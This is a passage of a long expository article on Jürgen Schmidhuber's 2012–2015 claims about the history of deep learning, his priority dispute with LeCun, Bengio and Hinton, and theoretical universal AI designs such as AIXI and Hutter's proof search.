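# Jürgen Schmidhuber's claims about deep learning, general AI and priority, 2012–2015

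## What the 2015 survey says deep learning is and where it came from

Jürgen Schmidhuber (born 1963) is a German computer scientist who has directed the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, in Lugano, since 1995. He and his first student, Sepp Hochreiter, invented long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network used in much of the commercial language software of the 2010s. In September 2026 he became Chief Scientific Advisor to a Tokyo company while keeping his other posts (Sakana AI, *The Next Frontier*, 2026). Between 2012 and 2015 he argued that deep learning was decades old, that a blueprint for general AI already existed in mathematics, and that machines would overtake humans within a few decades.

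The claim about the age of deep learning came when credit for the method had become valuable. In 2012 a deep neural network from the University of Toronto got the best results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test computer vision programs. Within a few years deep learning went from a minority interest to the main method of AI. The usual history also credits Toronto. *A Decade of Deep Learning* (2024), for example, says that the term became popular in the 2000s with a type of network from Geoffrey Hinton's group, and that the method had begun to dominate AI by 2012. A history that starts in 1965 credits other people, and credit in science brings prizes, money and students. Schmidhuber had a stake in this, since his laboratory had won contests with deep networks before 2012.

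### Networks, weights and backpropagation

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often an S-shaped curve that squeezes it into a narrow range. The result goes to other units. Training means changing the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

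Units usually sit in layers. In a *feedforward* network, signals pass once from input to output. A *recurrent* network has loops, so a unit's value at one moment can influence its value at the next, which gives the network a memory. A *convolutional* network is a feedforward network, used mostly for images, that applies the same small filter at every position, so a few weights cover a large area. Deep learning means training networks with many successive adjustable steps between input and output.

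The hard part is working out how a weight near the input contributed to an error at the output. *Backpropagation* does this with the chain rule of calculus. For example, a network might have three weights in a chain, with a unit after each that simply passes on its weighted input. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2, 0.5 and 3, the output is 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If the target is 2, the output is too high by 1, which is the error signal. The last weight's contribution is this signal times the value that entered the weight, or 1 × 1 = 1. Passing the signal back through the last weight makes it 1 × 3 = 3. The middle weight received the value 2, so its contribution is 3 × 2 = 6. Passing the signal back through the middle weight makes it 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The first weight received the input of 1, so its contribution is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. Each weight is then changed slightly in the direction opposite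 to the sign of its contribution.

Every backward step reuses the result of the one before it, so the whole backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forward once. Changing each weight separately to measure its effect would instead take a million runs for a million weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats backpropagation as just the chain rule, used to adjust all of a network's parameters at once.

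### From a timeline to 888 references

Schmidhuber began with a short text, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 ++ Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), which described a network he had built in Munich and appended a timeline of fourteen brief entries. He put the draft on the web on 20 September 2013 and asked experts for corrections, an experiment he called "massive open online peer review". The people he thanked for comments included Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whose account of the field he later attacked, and several of the pioneers whose dates were at issue.

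The survey, Schmidhuber (2014), *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, went through the same process on a larger scale. He posted four versions between 30 April and 8 October 2014. In mid-May Schmidhuber (2014) sent a draft with about 800 references to a mailing list of computational neuroscientists and asked for the missing ones. Two weeks later he had more than 850. The 88-page October version has 888. The journal *Neural Networks* printed it the next year as Schmidhuber (2015), *Deep learning in neural networks*.

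Most of the survey is a history, with dates, of supervised learning (from examples with the right answer attached) and unsupervised learning (from data without answers). A shorter part covers reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and gets only occasional rewards. It also covers a less familiar idea, the search for short programs that encode networks. A recurrent network can have a million weights, too many to find by trial and error, but one can search instead for a short list of numbers that a program expands into all the weights. Jan Koutník and colleagues at IDSIA used this method in 2013 to evolve a network of over a million weights that steered a simulated racing car from video images.

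### How the survey measures depth

The survey starts from a question that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky raised in 1963: which adjustable parts of a learning system deserve credit for its success, or blame for its failure? Schmidhuber writes that deep learning "is about accurately assigning credit across many such stages" of computation, and he wanted to put a number on "many".

Schmidhuber describes one run of a network as a sequence of events, each of which is either an input value or the value of one unit at one moment. A *credit assignment path* is a chain of events in which each may directly influence the next. Its depth is the number of links from the first one with a modifiable weight to the end of the path, including that first link. Later links count even if their own weights are fixed. A path with no modifiable link has depth 0.

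If a run meets the criterion for solving a problem, such as a total error below some threshold, its weights are called a *solution*, and the *solution depth* is the depth of the deepest path in that run. The *problem depth* is the smallest solution depth possible for a network with a given wiring.

In a feedforward network with three layers of trainable weights, a path runs from an input through two intermediate units to an output. Its depth is 3 because the first link is modifiable and three events follow the input. Freezing the first layer of weights starts the count one link later and reduces the depth to 2. If only the first layer is trainable, the depth is still 3.

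A recurrent network with a single intermediate unit that feeds back into itself also has three weights: one from the input, one on the loop, and one to the output. If it receives an input at step 1 and its output is read at step 100, the longest path has one link from the input to the unit, 99 links from each step to the next, and one link to the output. Its depth is therefore 101, more than thirty times that of the other network, even though both have the same number of weights.

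In a feedforward network, the number of layers after the input limits the depth. Recurrent networks generally have no limit, which is why Schmidhuber calls them, "in a sense", the deepest of all. He asked experts where shallow learning ends and deep learning begins, but got no conclusive answer. He gives no number for deep learning itself and settles for a working threshold under which problems of depth greater than 10 require *very deep learning*.

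### The methods, from 1965 to 1997

The oldest deep networks in the survey come from Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who published their *group method of data handling* in 1965. Each unit computes a polynomial of its inputs. The method builds the network one layer at a time, fitting each layer's units to the training data by regression. It then tests the units on separate data, removes those that do not help, and uses the outputs of the rest as inputs to the next layer. The data therefore determine both the number of layers and the width of each. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. Schmidhuber calls these networks "perhaps the first" feedforward deep learning systems.

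That method passes no error signal from layer to layer. Backpropagation does, and it was developed in several steps. In control theory, Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 passed derivatives backwards through multi-stage systems, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation to use only the chain rule. Their procedures worked back one complete stage at a time and did not take advantage of missing connections. Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis gave the efficient version for arbitrary, sparsely connected networks of operations, with computer code, but did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in a 1981 conference paper, published in the proceedings in 1982. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986 and showed experimentally that the intermediate layers learn useful representations of the data.

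*A Decade of Deep Learning* gives much the same order of events and remarks that few people appreciated what backpropagation meant for deep networks until Rumelhart and his colleagues. The two histories differ less on dates than on how to divide credit between whoever first wrote a method down and whoever got others to use it.

By the late 1980s backpropagation had disappointed people. It worked for networks with few layers, but extra layers often brought no benefit. Hochreiter's diploma thesis of 1991, which Schmidhuber supervised, identified a main reason. As the error signal travels back through the network, it is multiplied at every step by a weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. If the product of these two is 0.9 each time, after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to about 0.00003 of its original size, and the early weights get practically no information about what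 to change. This is the *vanishing gradient* problem. If the product is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable, which is called the *exploding gradient* problem. Both problems affect any deep network, and recurrent networks most, because they are so deep.

Schmidhuber's own first answer, described in a 1991 report and a 1992 journal article, was the *history compressor*, a stack of recurrent networks. The lowest network trains, without labels, to predict the next item of a sequence. Once it predicts well, only the items it got wrong go up to the next network, which therefore receives a shorter sequence and works on a slower time scale. That network trains in the same way and sends its own errors further up. No information is lost, because the lower network can regenerate whatever it predicts correctly. At the top, the sequence may be so short that ordinary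 supervised training with backpropagation works. A 1993 experiment involved a task of depth 1,200. The stack can also be collapsed by training a lower network to predict the inner states of the slower one above it, until the lower network can bridge the long gaps alone.

Such training on unlabelled data before the real task is called *unsupervised pre-training*. Hinton's group used it for feedforward networks in 2006, when, according to Schmidhuber, the term "deep learning" came into use. He considers the 2006 networks conceptually similar to his stack but in a certain sense less general, because they handled fixed patterns and his handled sequences.

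LSTM, first presented in a 1995 report and then in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 article, addresses the shrinking factor directly. Its core is a unit that passes on its value unchanged and connects to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0. The factor at every backward step is then exactly 1, so the product is still 1 after a thousand steps. A unit that only repeats its value would be useless, so it is surrounded by trainable units, some of which regulate what enters and leaves the memory by multiplying signals up or down. According to the survey, earlier recurrent networks could fail when relevant events were only ten steps apart, while LSTM networks learned to connect events thousands of steps apart.

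One test used strings of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s and then equally many *c*'s. After training on strings with at most ten of each letter, LSTM networks handled strings with a thousand of each. With a different training algorithm, they handled ten million of each and could still detect a single missing *b*. Hochreiter, now a professor in Linz, has continued to develop the design. *Recording available* (Maier, 2026) includes the abstract of Hochreiter's talk presenting its successor, xLSTM, for use in robots and other machines.

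### Does the definition hold up?

Counting the links along a path reveals depth that a drawing of a network can hide. A recurrent network with one small loop looks trivial on paper, but training it by backpropagation over a long sequence is as hard as training a feedforward network with a layer for every step. Hochreiter's analysis applies to both for the same reason. The count also distinguishes depth from duration. A feedforward network that receives a long stretch of a recording all at once can classify it with three layers, so the problem stays shallow however long the recording is.

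As Schmidhuber acknowledges, depth is a poor guide to difficulty. He and Hochreiter showed in 1996 that guessing weights at random solved some deep benchmark problems faster than the methods being tested on them. The definition of depth also counts links that could carry influence, even if they don't, so a recurrent network that only has to repeat the last of 100 inputs still contains a path of depth 101.

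The survey's definition of depth fits Ivakhnenko's method awkwardly. When the method fits the eighth layer, the seven below it are already frozen, so the only modifiable link on any path is the last one, and the depth is 1. Schmidhuber assigns the same depth to certain later recurrent networks in which only the output weights are trainable. He also notes that Kunihiko Fukushima, whose Neocognitron of 1979 introduced the convolutional design, did not really face the deep learning problem, since he set the weights by local rules or by hand. He makes no such reservation about Ivakhnenko. It seems right that the finished network had eight learned layers, each built on those below, and that this was new in 1965. That supports the claim that people were training deep networks in the 1960s, but it does not show that anyone was then assigning credit across many layers at once, which is how the survey's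 opening pages describe deep learning.

Then there is the suspicion that Schmidhuber built the yardstick to suit his own work. Some of the evidence points that way. The feedforward networks whose depth he reports from before 2006 have depths like 3, 5 or 6, or Ivakhnenko's eight layers. His own group's recurrent systems have depths of 1,000 and more. The threshold of 10 falls neatly between them, and he gives the title "Very Deep Learner" to two systems only, the history compressor and LSTM. The treatment of fixed links matters here too. In a footnote Schmidhuber mentions the alternative of counting modifiable links alone. On that count the path straight through an LSTM memory unit, from input to output, has a depth of 2 instead of a thousand or so, because the connection that carries the memory is fixed. (Other paths, through the trainable units around it, would stay long.)

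But the ranking of recurrent networks does not depend on that choice. An ordinary recurrent network with a trainable loop is deep on either count, and the vanishing gradient is a real obstacle whoever discovered it. Schmidhuber also acknowledges in his preface that his "special familiarity" with his own group's work surely introduced a bias. He is critical of some of that work, writing that his laboratory's fast convolutional networks of 2011 were a breakthrough in efficient coding but not "in the scientific sense", and he lists methods that beat LSTM on certain tasks.

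Schmidhuber seems to have improved the survey's handling of credit after the 2013 draft, because of either the public review or second thoughts. In the draft he wrote that most contest-winning systems used one of two techniques "developed in my lab". The corresponding sentence of the survey drops those words and dates the ingredients of the convolutional technique to other people's work in 1979, 1989 and 1992. The bigger change concerns Ivakhnenko. Despite his declared obsession with credit, Schmidhuber left Ivakhnenko out of his published timeline of December 2013, which begins with research on the visual cortex in 1962. Ten months later, the survey had a section devoted to him. In June 2015, Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* faulted three colleagues for the same omission, calling Ivakhnenko "the father of deep learning".

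### What others made of it as history

Few people have published assessments of the survey as a work of history, and those who have are practitioners. In a 2016 blog review, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, the software technologist Adrian Colyer called it a "wonderful treasure trove". He counted 35 pages of text and 53 of references, and estimated that reading the cited works would take him about four and a half years at his pace of some 200 papers a year. As that proportion suggests, the survey is strong on who published what and when, but long stretches contain little else. It mostly doesn't explain why a method went unused for twenty years or who had actually read whom.

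Independent writers agree with Schmidhuber's central point that the ideas are old. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (Wang and Raj, 2017) traces many of them back more than half a century, although it begins with early theories of how the brain associates ideas and gives a prominent place to the belief networks of the 2000s. The 1965 date also appears in *Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter of a Polish university course, which lists Ivakhnenko and Lapa under "early deep learning".

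In *Five Months in Munich*, a June 2026 essay on Schmidhuber's reports from 1991, akmaier grants their influence on the field but warns in the subtitle against "Erasing the Decades That Made It Scale". The survey contains good evidence that those later decades were important. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group set a record in reading handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, which was already decades old, on graphics processors that ran it up to fifty times faster than ordinary ones. He concluded that progress in using modern hardware seemed to have mattered more than progress in algorithms. If so, the age of the algorithms cannot by itself explain why they started winning when they did.

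## The 2015 critique of the Nature review and the dispute over credit

On 28 May 2015, *Nature* published a nine-page review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. Schmidhuber responded online in June with his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. The three had used the word "conspiracy" to describe themselves. LeCun, for example, did so in a magazine interview that February. All three had funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

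### A rule and nine complaints

Schmidhuber starts from a rule about credit that he says young fields should adopt from mathematics. Under this rule, the inventor of a method gets credit for inventing it, and someone else who popularizes it gets credit only for popularizing it. People who reinvent a method without knowing of the earlier work "must at least make it clear later", once they find out.

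He then lists nine complaints. In his account, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton:

1. never mention Ivakhnenko, who published working learning algorithms for deep networks from 1965 on;
2. cite their own papers on backpropagation, and a few others, but not its inventors;
3. write that researchers whom CIFAR brought together revived interest in deep feedforward networks around 2006, and cite only their own laboratories for this;
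4. point to their own unsupervised pre-training since 2006, but not to the history compressor of 1992 or to Ballard's 1987 work on stacked autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input);
5. describe a recent shift from unsupervised to supervised learning, although his group had made the same shift in the 1990s, and discuss graphics chips without citing Oh and Jung, who ran neural networks on them in 2004;
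6. write that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012, despite earlier contest wins, and leave out Weng, who in 1992 introduced max-pooling (keeping only the largest of several neighbouring filter outputs);
7. report successes of feedforward networks in speech recognition in 2009 and 2012, but not those of LSTM in 2007;
8. present networks with a separate memory as recent proposals, when very similar ones date from the early 1990s;
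9. mention recurrent networks that learn where to look, but not that he and Huber introduced them in 1991.

The last six complaints may be correct, but they all involve work by Schmidhuber or his group, so the case for the forgotten pioneers depends mainly on the first three.

The review's 103 references support much of this. Ivakhnenko, Linnainmaa, Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus are all absent, as is Schmidhuber's survey, which had been on the web for a year. About half of the works list LeCun, Bengio or Hinton as an author, including all four papers cited for the revival of 2006. The review's nine pages had no room for the survey's 888 references, but they had room for a sentence on the 1960s. The list does include Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, an IDSIA paper on recognizing traffic signs, and the 1997 LSTM paper, with a note calling LSTM "a crucial ingredient in recent advances with recurrent networks".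 Schmidhuber's critique mentions none of these three citations.

Outside readers noticed the gap. The blog post *Deep learning in Nature* (2015) recommends the review as a guide to the state of the art but calls its history "somewhat, er, compressed". Marcus, in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, makes a similar complaint about common sense, which the review mentions once, without a citation. Marcus is not neutral either, since he accuses LeCun of taking credit for Marcus's early doubts about large language models.

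### Backpropagation

Nobody seriously disputes the order in which backpropagation developed. Control theorists came first, in the early 1960s, followed by Linnainmaa's efficient version in 1970 and Werbos's application to neural networks, published in 1982. The critique adds that, between Linnainmaa and Werbos, Dreyfus used the derivatives to adjust the weights of controllers in 1973, and that by 1980 Speelpenning's software could derive the backward pass automatically for any network of differentiable operations.

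Schmidhuber especially credits Linnainmaa with handling sparse connections. According to *Who invented backpropagation?*, the methods of the 1960s did not explicitly address links that skip layers. Liu also considers sparsity vital in an independent essay, *Backstory of backpropagation*. If a computation has 1,000 values and each one influences every later one, the backward pass has 499,500 links to process. If each influences only the next two, there are 1,997. But in a plain layered network, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, so there are no missing links between neighbouring layers to exploit. The procedure of the 1960s would have done about as well for such networks, so the control theorists already had most of the mathematics behind the networks of 1986.

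In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams contributed a demonstration that such networks form useful internal representations. Schmidhuber grants them this, but remarks that their computers were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. They did not cite the inventors. The 2015 review places the beginning before 1986, citing Werbos's 1974 thesis and 1985 papers by David Parker and by LeCun. Schmidhuber objects that the 1974 thesis lacked the efficient form.

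This complaint is strongest under the last part of his rule, about owning up later. LeCun wrote in his reply that his 1987 thesis had connected backpropagation with the methods of Bryson, Kelley and Dreyfus, and that he had published on this in 1988. So at least one author of the review had known of the control theorists for 28 years. He had not hidden the connection, but readers new to the field would not learn of the control theorists from the *Nature* review.

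In April 2020, Hinton conceded most of Schmidhuber's point about credit for backpropagation. The Honda Prize had credited Hinton with creating the method, and Schmidhuber had published a 6,300-word protest. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 paper did not cite those people because its authors did not know the history. He claimed only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting representations, which made it popular. He had told the interviewer Martin Ford much the same, calling it a rare case of an academic who feels he has had too much credit. Schmidhuber had asked for almost exactly this distinction between inventor and popularizer, but the quarrel continued.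 Analytics India Magazine's *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn’t Invent Backpropagation* describes how Hinton also attacked Schmidhuber's conduct, and how Schmidhuber answered that personal attacks left his facts unchallenged.

### The revival of 2006

The pre-training of 2006 and the history compressor of 1992 both build a stack of networks from the bottom up, train each one without labels on what the one below passes on, and leave supervised training to the end. Schmidhuber also sees a shared justification, which is that each level is meant to give a more compact description of the data. The length of a description is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to what actually occurs. An item predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit to describe, and one predicted with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

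The history compressor passed up only the inputs it failed to predict, whereas Hinton's 2006 networks passed up a new description of the entire input. Hinton's networks were built from restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn which input patterns are probable. Unsupervised training gave each layer good starting weights, which backpropagation then refined. Removing the loops from the history compressor would not alone produce this method, because a single still image has no next item to predict.

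Schmidhuber's phrase "very similar in spirit and justification" therefore seems fair, and the review should have cited the 1992 article. But Ballard's 1987 stacked autoencoders, which the critique covers in half a sentence, look like a closer precedent for the feedforward work.

His attack on the word "revived" is weaker. He objects that by 2006 many researchers had been using networks of Ivakhnenko's type for decades, and that by 2003 Sven Behnke had trained a deep convolutional network to clean up damaged images. But the review's sentence is about interest, and Schmidhuber's own rule gives people credit for arousing interest. He also faults the review for not citing earlier users of the term "deep learning", Rina Dechter in 1986 and Igor Aizenberg and colleagues in 2000. But eighteen months earlier, in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, he had written that the term was coined around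 2006.

### Convolutional networks before 2012

Schmidhuber's main evidence against the word "forsaken" is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a contest with more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes. The final was held at a neural network conference in San Jose in 2011. His team entered a committee of convolutional networks, combining their outputs. The table shows results from GTSRB.

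| Entry | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | 0.54% |
| Human performance | 98.84% | 1.16% |
| Sermanet, multi-scale convolutional networks | 98.31% | 1.69% |
| CAOR, random forests | 96.14% | 3.86% |

The critique describes the system as twice as good as humans and three times as good as the nearest competing program, which LeCun had co-authored. Both figures are right if performance is measured by the number of errors. The lead was new, however. GTSRB's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*, from January 2011, lists IDSIA's best entries at 98.98% correct and Sermanet's at 98.97%.

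Schmidhuber writes that the 2012 ImageNet winner, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, was "very similar" to this system. The designs were. Both systems were convolutional networks with max-pooling, trained by backpropagation on graphics chips. The Toronto network added rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. Schmidhuber considers these helpful but unnecessary, since his group had won contests without them. The tasks were less similar, as ImageNet had a thousand categories of everyday objects instead of 43 signs. The Toronto team almost halved the previous error rate on a problem that computer vision researchers cared about.

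A victory at a neural network conference is weak evidence about whether mainstream computer vision had "forsaken" convolutional networks. The top two programs both used them, which shows that specialists had not abandoned them. CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, included work by Schmidhuber's group in its programme in the summer of 2012, a few months before the ImageNet result, which is stronger evidence for his case. LeCun replied that his papers on convolutional networks had been rejected or ignored for over 15 years before IDSIA took up the idea. He has a stake in the story, but he probably didn't invent the rejections. The review's sentence seems roughly right about the mainstream, but unfair in treating 2012 as the turning point without mentioning 2011.

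Another complaint, raised by a participant in Schmidhuber's 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, was that his laboratory had not released the code behind its contest wins. This may help explain why the earlier win had less effect, since other groups adopt a method faster when they can run it.

### Did hardware matter more than algorithms?

In his fifth complaint, Schmidhuber repeats the survey's claim that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms. He cites the record that IDSIA's Dan Cireșan and colleagues set in 2010 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their plain feedforward network got 0.35% of the test digits wrong, compared with 1.2% for the pre-trained network of 2006. Schmidhuber later said that the basic algorithms behind the 2011 traffic-sign win were also all at least twenty years old.

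Comparing the result with 1.2% overstates the hardware's contribution, because Cireșan's team also trained on distorted copies of the digits, which give a network more varied examples to learn from. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* contains a fairer comparison, with an earlier standard network that had reached 0.7%, apparently with the same kind of distortions. If so, faster chips, and the bigger networks and longer training they allow, would account for halving the error, which is a large improvement. But a convolutional network had already reached 0.39% without the new speed, because its architecture suits images. That was only four more errors per ten thousand digits than the record.

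If the early inventors got meagre results because computers were too slow, they cannot be blamed for those results, and their priority stands. But then a large share of the credit for the successes after 2010 goes to the people who built fast chips and those who learned to program them, and less to anyone's equations from 1970 or 1991.

### LeCun's reply

LeCun answered that June in a comment, which the Chinese blog post *深度学习大神也撕逼?* reprints in English. He thought it pointless to go through the nine items and disputed the rule instead.

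LeCun wrote that many people knew the chain rule and saw that it could be applied backwards through a system of several steps. In the 1960s, many were also looking for a way to train networks with several layers. He argued that the connection between the two looks obvious only in hindsight, because nobody made it and showed it working until the mid-1980s. Even Rumelhart, who had the idea early, needed several years with Hinton to get it to work. LeCun compared this to flight, where Clément Ader's aeroplane left the ground under its own power in 1890, but the Wright brothers get most of the credit because they built the first fully controllable one. He also asked whether Leonardo da Vinci should get the credit for the helicopter.

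This is a good argument, and Schmidhuber's list of names does not refute it. The critique gives no example of a neural network that learned something useful by backpropagation before the 1980s. Dreyfus came close in 1973 when he adjusted the weights of controllers by their gradients, which is what training means, but the controllers were not neural networks. The question about Leonardo also exposes a weakness in the rule, which has no natural stopping point. Schmidhuber himself ends with a "little quibble" that the pattern recognition of the 1950s resembles the linear regression of Gauss and Legendre in the early 1800s.

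Still, LeCun's analogy is about who deserves most of the credit, whereas the complaints are mostly about who deserves a mention, which LeCun does give Ader. He also remarks that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used many of his ideas and that nobody hears him complain. But he had less to complain about, because the *Nature* review cites his 1990 and 1998 papers on convolutional networks and describes the 1990 paper as the first on such networks trained by backpropagation.

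The rule does not cover the person who makes an idea work. Dettmers (2017) describes such a person in a thought experiment. One person has all the ideas of deep learning and a second explains them to the whole world, but nobody can get them to run, so most people soon abandon them. Then a third person, who can neither invent nor explain, writes code that works. LeCun made a similar argument in late 2022, when he told Analytics India Magazine that there is "a whole chain of contributions", from the idea through work on real problems to products. He added that Schmidhuber seems to want all the credit to go to whoever had the germ of an idea. The 2015 rule does not assign credit that way, although LeCun's remark may describe how some of Schmidhuber's interventions come across.

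### Prizes and further claims

A month after the critique, Schmidhuber sat on a panel with LeCun and Bengio, as Cho recounts in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*. Relations then got worse. In 2016 LeCun told the *New York Times* that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and kept claiming credit he did not deserve. The same year, Schmidhuber interrupted a conference session by Ian Goodfellow, who is known for generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that a second cannot tell from real data. Schmidhuber said he had done very similar work earlier. According to Analytics India Magazine, the community generally sided with Goodfellow.

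Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, whose review Schmidhuber had criticised, received the 2018 Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs", according to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020). The word "engineering" fits LeCun's view of credit well, while Schmidhuber contests "conceptual". Hinton called the award a sign that computer scientists accepted "that this stuff isn't crazy", in the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, which agrees with LeCun's memory of years on the margins. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (June 2022), Schmidhuber asked colleagues to check his point-by-point critique of the award's justification, as they had checked his survey. That December he published the 97-page *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), which he revised again at the end of 2025.

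Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) attributes the award to work on Boltzmann machines and artificial neural networks. Schmidhuber was again among the critics, but some descriptions of Hinton's work had moved closer to his view. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, credits Hinton with "popularizing backpropagation" rather than inventing it. Hopfield's credit is also disputed. When Sakana AI announced Schmidhuber's appointment in September 2026, it called Shun-Ichi Amari the true pioneer of Hopfield networks.

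*Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) discusses a December 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues, by then the most cited scientific article of the century. Their networks carry each block's input around it unchanged and add it to the output, which makes it easier for the error signal to travel back through the layers. akmaier traces the idea from Hochreiter's 1991 thesis through LSTM to the Highway Networks that Schmidhuber published with two students in May 2015, seven months before He's paper. This is one of Schmidhuber's stronger cases, because the fixed weight of 1.0 in LSTM preserves the error signal across time steps as residual connections do across layers. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, September 2026) makes a similar claim about programs that improve how they learn, and dates the first concrete algorithms to his diploma thesis.

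## Universal AI and the Gödel machine: was there already a blueprint for general AI?

Schmidhuber's claim about general AI was about designs that nobody had been able to run in full, whereas his disputes over credit were about methods in everyday use.

In *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012), Schmidhuber claimed that a blueprint of a universal AI already existed. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *The Singularity* (2010) argued that machines smarter than humans would design still smarter ones. Chalmers saw software as the main obstacle, because "we have to find the right algorithms, and no-one has come close". He did know about part of the blueprint. In a footnote ten pages later, he gives Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a theoretical example of a self-improving system and mentions "large practical obstacles". Schmidhuber joins the two passages in one quotation.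 He and Chalmers therefore disagreed more about whether a design that nobody can run counts as coming close than about what existed.

The blueprint consists of three designs developed at IDSIA between 2000 and 2003. Marcus Hutter, who worked there on one of Schmidhuber's grants, produced AIXI and a proof-based search algorithm. Schmidhuber added the Gödel machine. All three are "universal" because they are optimal, in some stated sense, over all computable environments or all well-defined problems.

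### AIXI

AIXI is a rule for choosing actions in an unknown environment. At each step, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each one a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. Environments that predict the observations badly lose weight as evidence comes in. AIXI then calculates the weighted average of future rewards for every possible course of action and takes the first step of the one with the highest average.

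Suppose there were only two candidate environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% of the total. In the first, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives none. In the second, the left lever gives none and the right lever gives 1. For a single pull, the left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the right one 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so AIXI pulls the left. If it gets no reward, AIXI rules out the first environment and switches to the right lever.

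No computer can run AIXI itself, because it considers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter's bounded variant, AIXI(t,l), considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. Before it starts to act, it searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overstate their own future reward. At each decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one that predicts the most reward. That can take t × 2ˡ steps, and for programs of 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

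Faster computers also would not solve the problem that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the choice of reference machine. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because a predictor sees the data whatever it believes, and changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. Its beliefs guide its actions, and it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

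Their main construction, the *dogmatic prior*, starts from any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They choose a reference machine that gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. An agent that follows the policy never gets evidence against this environment. If the environment has 100 times the weight of all the normal ones together, the expected reward for deviating is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01, or 1% of the maximum, from doing so.

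Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Schmidhuber had listed Pareto optimality among AIXI's merits in 2003, but a property that every policy has, even one that does nothing, is not a reason to prefer AIXI. This result came three years after the exchange with Chalmers, so Schmidhuber could not have taken it into account then. But Laurent Orseau had already shown in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment.

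One possible repair is to allow only "natural" reference machines, ones that a standard machine can simulate with a short program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. Extra exploration helps more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to the weights and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Sooner or later, such an agent would test the dogmatic prior's threat and find it false, but it would also walk into a real trap. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but call it "a relative theory".

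### Hutter's search over proofs

The second design is for problems with a precise specification, such as multiplying two matrices. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, runs three processes side by side:

- The first, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in order of length. It picks out those proving that some program solves the problem within some time bound.
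- The second, also with 10%, calculates what these bounds come to for the input at hand.
- The third, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest bound so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes.

For an input x, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven time bound of any correct program, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that bound, and d and c do not depend on x. Schmidhuber gives the first factor as 1+ε, where ε can be any positive number. The 2002 article gets it down only to 4+ε, but the difference is trivial next to the size of c.

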